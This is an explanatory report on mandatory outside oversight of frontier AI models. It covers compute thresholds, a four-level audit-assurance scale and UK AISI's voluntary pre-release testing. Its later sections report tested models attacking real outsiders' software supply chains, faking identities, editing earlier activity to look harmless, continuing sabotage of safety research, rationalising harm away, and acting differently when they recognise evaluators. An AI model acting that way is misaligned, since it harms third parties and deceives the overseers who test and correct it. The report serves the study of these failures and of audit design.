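# Mandatory independent oversight of powerful AI systems before training and before release

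## What independent oversight before training and before release means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models. These companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train, use and sell. Under independent oversight, people the company does not control examine the model, or the plans for it, and report what they find. The oversight is mandatory when the law requires companies to submit to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains often face more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do.

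Lawmakers worry most about large-scale harms. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the incident might be an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, or a model escaping its developer's control.

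### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, the developer chooses its size, gathers data and reserves chips, often for months. A reviewer cannot test the model yet, but can read the plan, inspect the training data, ask how the company would protect the trained model from theft, and study smaller models of the same design to predict what the large one will do. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that such findings should influence whether the company trains the model at all. Stopping a project costs the least at this stage, but the evidence for doing so is also at its weakest. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, conceded that no method could reliably establish whether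 a planned model would have a given dangerous capability.

The large training run, which engineers call pre-training, comes next. During this run, the model learns general abilities from a vast body of text and other data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from the start of this run and treat anything the developer does to it afterwards as work on the same model. A reviewer can test unfinished versions during the run, and a reviewer with the necessary powers can halt the run or make the company change it.

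Further training makes the raw model usable by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Developers often also keep a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. A reviewer with access to both versions can find out what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. A reviewer could also require stronger safeguards before anyone puts the model to use. Fist and colleagues point out that the line between this stage and release is already blurred, because developers often have large numbers of paid workers outside the company rate the model's answers.

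Companies usually start using a model internally well before the public sees it. Anthropic used an early version of its model Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, while OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), which gives these dates, warns that such models, and the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's own code. A review timed only to release would miss this period, whereas a reviewer involved earlier could examine those permissions and the logs of what the model did, and could limit its work inside the company.

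Laws differ in how they treat a company's internal use of its own models. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a company's own use, but it separately requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information about unreleased models to oversee them, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

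Before release, reviewers can test a nearly finished product. They can try to misuse it as a criminal would, probe its safeguards, and check the company's account of the product and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American government testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. A reviewer with legal power could block the release or attach conditions, such as a trial with a small group of trusted users. If the company plans to let people download the model, this is the last chance to stop it, because nobody can recall the copies and people who have them can train them further.

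Models also change after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most capable models, would let outsiders assess proposed updates before they take effect. If a model runs on the company's own servers, a reviewer could demand new tests or withdrawal. In the European Union, a firm that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

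### Evaluation, audit, safety case and licence

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate Mythos Preview's virology skills, Anthropic compared three groups of people working on protocols: one used a helpful-only version of the model, one used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and one had no AI help. The difference between the groups estimates how much the new model adds to what a would-be attacker could already do.

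An audit checks a company's conduct and claims against a standard or the company's own rules. Illinois, for example, requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. A company with a dangerous model can pass a compliance audit if the rules are weak. Even a full evaluation of the model reveals little about whether the company guards it properly.

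A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer normally writes it. The reviewer's job is to look for flaws in it. A safety case could use a structure from Delaney and colleagues, in which a model can do deliberate harm inside a company only if it has the means, the motive and the opportunity. If a developer concedes that its model is skilled enough to sabotage research but argues that monitoring and narrow permissions leave it no opportunity, the reviewer would test the monitoring.

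A licence is permission to do something that is illegal without it. Fist and colleagues proposed requiring one for any training run above a set amount of computing power. A regulator would grant it to developers that met safety standards, including evaluation by outsiders. Of these four instruments, only the licence can stop a developer by itself. The others provide reasons to stop one, but someone else must have the authority to act on them.

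### What makes a reviewer independent

People call a reviewer independent in at least three senses, and a reviewer can satisfy one while failing the others.

Money can compromise an evaluator's independence. The auditors of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had incentives not to criticise their client, and Anderljung and colleagues treat the case as a warning for AI. Fist and colleagues would ban payment that depends on the result and stop evaluators from selling other services to the companies they judge. Even with both rules, the company under review would often still pay its evaluator, so a conflict of interest would remain.

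Who appoints the reviewer matters even when the fee is fixed, because a company that picks its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors.

Other people benefit from a review only if the reviewers can publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues write that reviewers who see confidential material today usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers have this influence because they control access. Even a government laboratory that takes no company money needs the company to give it access, and whoever grants access holds what Anderljung and colleagues call a de facto veto.

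### Computing-power thresholds

Review of every AI project would be impossible, so lawmakers need a rule that picks out the frontier, preferably one that a company can apply before it has a model to test. Most have settled on the amount of computation that goes into training. The unit is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters all the time, the European Commission gives this approximation:

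operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six arises because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A second method counts chips instead. On the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of which the run achieves), the training would occupy 50,000 chips for about eight weeks.

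That model falls just above the threshold of 10^26 operations that California, New York and Illinois all use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three states reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the total number of operations before the large training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU threshold. Developers only have to inform the Commission and may go ahead with training.

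Computing thresholds are less precise than the arithmetic suggests. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, so the true figure for the example could lie anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, on either side of the American threshold. Under the European rules, a developer must count the computation it spends on generating private training data, including data it throws away, but it need not count the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it passes to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A capable model can therefore have a modest official total, and better data and algorithms can also reduce the computation a capable model needs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly treats computing power as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look.

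A fixed training compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of public models above 10^26 operations at two in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. A threshold set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a steady number of models, about 14 to 16.

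### How the demand arose in 2023

The best-known early call for review before training came from a developer, OpenAI, in its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out its plans for AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI thought it important that efforts like its own submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It was more tentative about training, saying that developers might "at some point" need to seek an independent review before starting to train a new system. It also favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

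About four weeks later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), quoted that sentence and answered, "That point is now." The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories would not pause, the institute wanted governments to make them. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, and the letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. The laboratories did not pause, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

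Over the following months, researchers turned the demand into specific proposals. In May a team led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind called for both developers and independent auditors to test for dangerous capabilities, as Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) reported. In July Fist and colleagues recommended risk assessments before training and again before release, and a new federal regulator to enforce minimum standards. In November Anderljung and colleagues listed what outside reviewers need, including deep access and legal protection against retaliation, and asked for at least six months of outside testing before any frontier release. For comparison, the outside evaluator METR later had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch.

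### The arguments for and against compulsion

Supporters of mandatory oversight start from the conflict of interest a company faces when it judges whether a model it stands to profit from is too dangerous to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Anderljung and colleagues draw a parallel with tobacco companies, which hid evidence of harm for about fifty years. Voluntary review does not remove the conflict, because a company can withdraw when it dislikes the reviewer, the schedule or the findings. It also puts companies that stay in at a disadvantage, since they bear a burden that their rivals avoid. A legal duty would put the same burden on all of them.

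Opponents point to that burden. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the US federal government has resisted state rules for fear of discouraging AI development. In response to such concerns, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. This argument is weaker if the number of models above a fixed threshold grows as forecast.

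A separate objection is that oversight would delay releases. OpenAI argued in its 2023 essay that developers and society learn about risks by releasing gradually stronger systems and correcting what goes wrong. By that reasoning, long reviews before each release would slow this learning and could make each new system a larger step up from the last.

Both camps worry that the tests are immature. A test loses value once developers train their models to pass it, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only under test conditions. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour outside scrutiny, warn that doing it poorly could create a false sense of security. Brundage and colleagues admit that the two most demanding levels on their scale of audits are not yet feasible, and propose starting with the best current practice and raising the standard over time. Until the tests improve, lawmakers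 who make review compulsory must decide whether a developer may proceed after an inconclusive result. Weak tests favour release if the developer may proceed, but can act as a ban if it has to wait.

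## A scale for how far an audit of an AI company can be trusted

Anyone who has to act on a review, especially an inconclusive one, needs to know how much the reviewer saw and how much they took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in a detailed plan for what independent experts should do at AI companies.

The plan has 48 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Miles Brundage led the work. He spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser, left in October 2024 and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched the day the paper came out. Other authors work at universities, at evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and at UL Solutions, a product-testing company.

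Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. AVERI does not plan to sell audits but hopes to run a few pilots. One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and sees audits as a way to check that companies follow its standards. That insurer and several of the evaluators, whose staff helped write the paper, could gain business if auditing spreads.

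### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little, for instance that it had thought about safety before releasing a model.

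The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's SB 53 does not cover this last category. The plan mainly concerns models that stay on the developer's servers, because downloadable models raise different problems.

The authors want auditors to examine whole companies because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways it can happen:

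- A developer runs many models at once. Its best-known product may be well guarded while an internal research version has wider permissions and fewer safeguards.
- Settings change. If an engineer relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, last month's result may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out when other software has it work through a long chain of steps.
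- A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on poorly guarded servers. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

An auditor would study the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Records of chip use can expose a training run that the company did not mention. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules, and therefore how far the auditor can trust the documents they produce.

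### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much the auditor checks directly. An auditor working at a high level might still conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, because the levels do not rank companies. The table summarises the levels and the authors' cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor may see | What the auditor takes on trust |
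|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs and written reasoning from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
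| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model; training data; any employee, decision or process; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That long-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |

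The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but would probably miss fraud. At AAL-3 they should catch most concealment, though a sceptic who expects the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a sceptic. The idea comes from arms control, and one intended use is checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

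The sums are small for large companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. But Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might drop a product rather than pay for even the lightest audit.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company states that "this model's safeguards stop biological misuse".

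In an AAL-1 audit, specialists would first switch off the model's filters and ask it their own unpublished biology questions to learn what it knows. They would then switch the filters on and spend a few weeks trying to get the same answers. If they failed, they could report that they had found no way past the safeguards in that time and through that interface. They could not say whether a more skilled attacker would also fail. They would also have to take the company's word that the public gets the same filters.

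An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's own biology tests to check whether it had reported only favorable results. The auditor would also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and check that the model's statistical signature matches that of the public product. The auditor would use incident records and interviews to learn how the company decided to release the model. The auditor could then conclude that the safeguards on this model worked as described and that staff had followed the company's release rules, but could still miss a version with weaker filters that was made for one customer and not included in the sample.

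An AAL-3 auditor should find that version, because AAL-3 gives access to every model and to an account of how the company uses its chips. If someone loosened the biology filter six months later, AAL-3 monitoring would detect the change and the certificate would lapse until the auditor reviewed it. At AAL-4, sealed records, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would support the same conclusion even if the company was determined to hide a copy without safeguards.

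None of these audits could prove that the safeguards "stop" misuse. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Even an AAL-4 audit could miss an attack that nobody has thought of, and current tests rarely cover an attacker who splits a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces across many accounts. Moving up the scale reduces doubts about the company more than doubts about the tests. The company would do better to claim something an auditor can check, such as that its safeguards withstood a stated number of hours of expert attack.

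### Kinds of access and the protection of secrets

With "black-box" access, an auditor sends questions to the model and reads the answers. This can show that a model will do something harmful, but it provides only weak evidence that the model cannot. "Gray-box" access also shows some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words, which may reveal knowledge that the final answer leaves out. "White-box" access lets the auditor inspect the weights and all the internal signals. Auditors may also need source code, training data, a helpful-only version of the model, and permission to test how easily further training removes its safeguards.

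Auditors can learn how a company behaves from its documents and staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. If he is right, AAL-1 gives auditors little of what they need, because it offers only a few interviews about who reports to whom.

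How often auditors examine something would depend on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining management and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and serious incidents as they occur, and using software to monitor the service offered to the public continuously. Auditors could also watch a company continuously from desks in its offices, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026.

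This access creates a security risk, because each auditor who can see a model's weights or training methods might leak them or have them stolen. The simplest protections the paper proposes are borrowed from the ways companies in other industries already share sensitive information with accountants, security testers and potential buyers. Auditors can work on the AI company's premises or on its laptops, under contracts that penalise leaks, and the company can divide its secrets so that no auditor sees them all.

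Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because companies often decline to promise that they will not train their models on them. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a chip, can run a test without showing the model to the auditor or the questions to the company. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in commercial use. More recently, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) described a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also described a separate scheme in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the questions therefore already looks practical. Protecting a full-sized frontier model during a deep inspection is harder,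 and until that works, the high levels of the scale depend mostly on vetting people.

### The level that current practice reaches

In January 2026 most outside evaluators had black-box access, often for a few weeks at most. Some found that the developer had changed the model during their tests. Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the time as AAL-1. They considered METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work to be one of the first audits to reach that level.

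They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a "near-term goal" for the leaders. A leader might be, for example, any company that had built a system in the past year no more than three months behind the best. They set no deadline for compliance, but they estimated that audits could become feasible at AAL-2 in early to mid-2026, at AAL-3 possibly in early 2027, and at AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The last two dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

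Evaluators have since looked beyond released products, as an AAL-2 audit should. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, but the assessment window was only four weeks. Evaluators have also been willing to disagree with a company. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), they judged that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with weaknesses in its sample size and framing.

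A company can still choose whether to be audited and by whom. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is an overstatement, because the British and American governments also test AI systems, but companies do select their private evaluators.

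### Whether publication could replace confidential access

Brundage and colleagues think the simpler policy of making companies publish more and letting everyone judge cannot be enough. A full description of the filters that block questions about weapons would help people get around them, and training methods are trade secrets. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, or tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Much of the material also takes an expert to interpret.

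Publication has advantages that get too little weight in the argument. Anyone, including critics no company would invite, can check a published claim and report what they find without permission. This work is also easier to spread across many topics and researchers than contracted audits are.

METR's reviews give some evidence for both sides. According to METR, the public version of Anthropic's 2025 report contains much of the evidence Anthropic cited for its claims. In the 2026 study of four companies, METR said the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it had marked. A careful outsider could have followed most of the reasoning in both cases, but could not have known that the missing parts were unimportant unless someone independent had read them. The authors' claim holds in this limited sense, even when confidential access reveals few new facts.

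The scale works only if the auditor can speak freely about what the company removed from the report. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions "are going to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Brundage and colleagues propose that the full report go to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators. The company would publish a summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out.

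Cryptography may one day let the public check a company's claims about its model without relying on an auditor. The company would use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This method still needs too much computation for large models, and it works only for properties that someone has defined exactly in advance. It might show that a company had used a particular filter, but nobody has defined "stops biological misuse" precisely enough to prove it.

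### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, and AI companies can outbid both for talent. Brundage and colleagues admit that evaluators could not meet the demand if every developer wanted the highest level, but they expect that broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. In an interview with Kahn, Brundage proposed assembling "dream teams" from accounting firms, security testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. These teams would have a wider range of skills, but they might not include enough people who understand how developers build frontier models. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they do not understand.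 Bringing in more firms and academics would also mean vetting more people before they could see secrets, which would make the security problem worse.

The shortage of auditors matters more now that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Brundage and colleagues had warned that demand exceeding the supply of good auditors encourages quick, shallow audits.

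Auditors also lack an agreed standard. The closest is AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. It covers the terms of the work, such as disclosing who the evaluator is, what access it had and what limits the company placed on publication. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls it an early "bronze standard" and says a detailed "gold standard" is still to be written. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise financial auditors. The new body would write the standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

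Such a body would have to decide who is qualified, and people already disagree about that. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove board members, and would give many seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Those rules would make the body harder to capture, but they would not settle whether an evaluator's worry about catastrophe counts as expertise or as bias.

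A newer difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognises an auditor. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, this changed the models' behaviour, and they tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer mention in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. Most of the safeguards that AAL-3 adds to AAL-2 guard against deception by the company and would not catch a model that behaves this way. Inspecting the model's internals, which begins at AAL-2, might catch it.

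Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private firms, with governments setting the rules and punishing negligence. They do not want one institution to control all oversight, and they doubt that governments can pay enough to keep experts. The UK AI Security Institute is at least one large exception, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to the paper. They recommend that governments first require audits of the AI systems they buy, and warn that a general mandate could burden developers without making AI safer. Brundage goes further and writes that government approval before deployment "will rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". Under this plan, an auditor could report that a model was dangerous but could not block its release.

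## Testing by consent at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models before release and publishes findings about them. No law obliges a developer to hand over a model, wait for the result or act on it. AISI is well resourced, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, so its record is a fair test of what voluntary testing can achieve. Brundage thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

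### What the companies hand over

Each company decides what AISI may see, and Anthropic has at times given it extensive access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations never released to the public, internal security information and early safeguards to attack, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. AISI can also switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking, and for some research it can read a model's full written reasoning. Most private evaluators had less access than AISI at the start of 2026.

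The institute tests both what models can do and what they tend to do. To measure hacking ability, it has AI agents search for protected data in "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One test of tendencies checked whether models sabotage AI safety research. The institute found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

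No rule fixes how long testing lasts, so the time available before release depends on when the company provides the model and when it plans to launch. A single test run can be short. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest successful attack on AISI's hardest cyber range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Interpreting the results takes longer, and the public may not hear of them until after the launch. On 28 September, AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's conduct, more than two weeks after the model became public.

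### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, when given a hacking exercise, would attack outsiders who had no part in it. It looked for supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the test took place before public release, with the cyber classifiers off. AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the outside world, so GPT-6 Astra could not touch a real system. The model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and it invented identities to deceive developers. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the attack rate.

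In October a team at AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind. Each scenario named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Agents on long tasks commonly work from such summaries because the full record of their work becomes too long for them to process at once. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from looking into an outside party to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

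| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
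| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it found no workable way to attack. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have attacked.

AISI's separate tests of ability suggest that models are quickly getting better at overcoming such obstacles. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder test networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's, while GPT-5.6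 Sol never did. The models had their safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so a real company would probably be harder to break into than these results suggest.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI turned to full simulation for GPT-6 Astra soon after a test on the open internet went wrong. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what a capable attacker could get from the models. Such settings were common practice among evaluators.

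On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

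AISI's review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The test revealed conduct that AISI had never seen so clearly outside a simulation. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so because it kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task. But AISI had also made the conduct more likely. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. These errors do not fully explain the conduct, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed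 to solve the task properly.

This test put strangers at risk without their consent. It could have left them worse off than no test at all, because the public could not get Mythos 5 in that configuration. Other testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises built by one evaluation partner. The partner's set-up had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a closed simulation. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A law that made testing compulsory would presumably lead to more tests like these, so it would need to set containment standards for testers as well as duties for developers.

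AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It also began building monitoring that can block an agent while it runs and adding checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and strengthened containment and monitoring. Both organisations agreed to let METR examine what happened in their tests.

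### What the replays showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI therefore had to establish whether the model had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

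After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this part of the study, all but Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

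Järviniemi and colleagues think "motivated reasoning" is the most likely explanation. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The team listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one. Every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Honest confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. The evidence for what caused the bias is weaker because the team knew little about how Anthropic had trained the model and relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers.

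Anthropic published its own investigation on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The two organisations had shared findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. This cooperation is a success for the voluntary system, especially as the findings embarrassed both parties.

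The replays also suggest that a compulsory test should do more than ask the model questions. If an examiner had only questioned Mythos 5, it would have given mostly correct answers about whom it must not harm. The problem appeared when the model had a long, difficult job to finish, and those conditions are the slowest and most dangerous to test.

### When a model recognises a test

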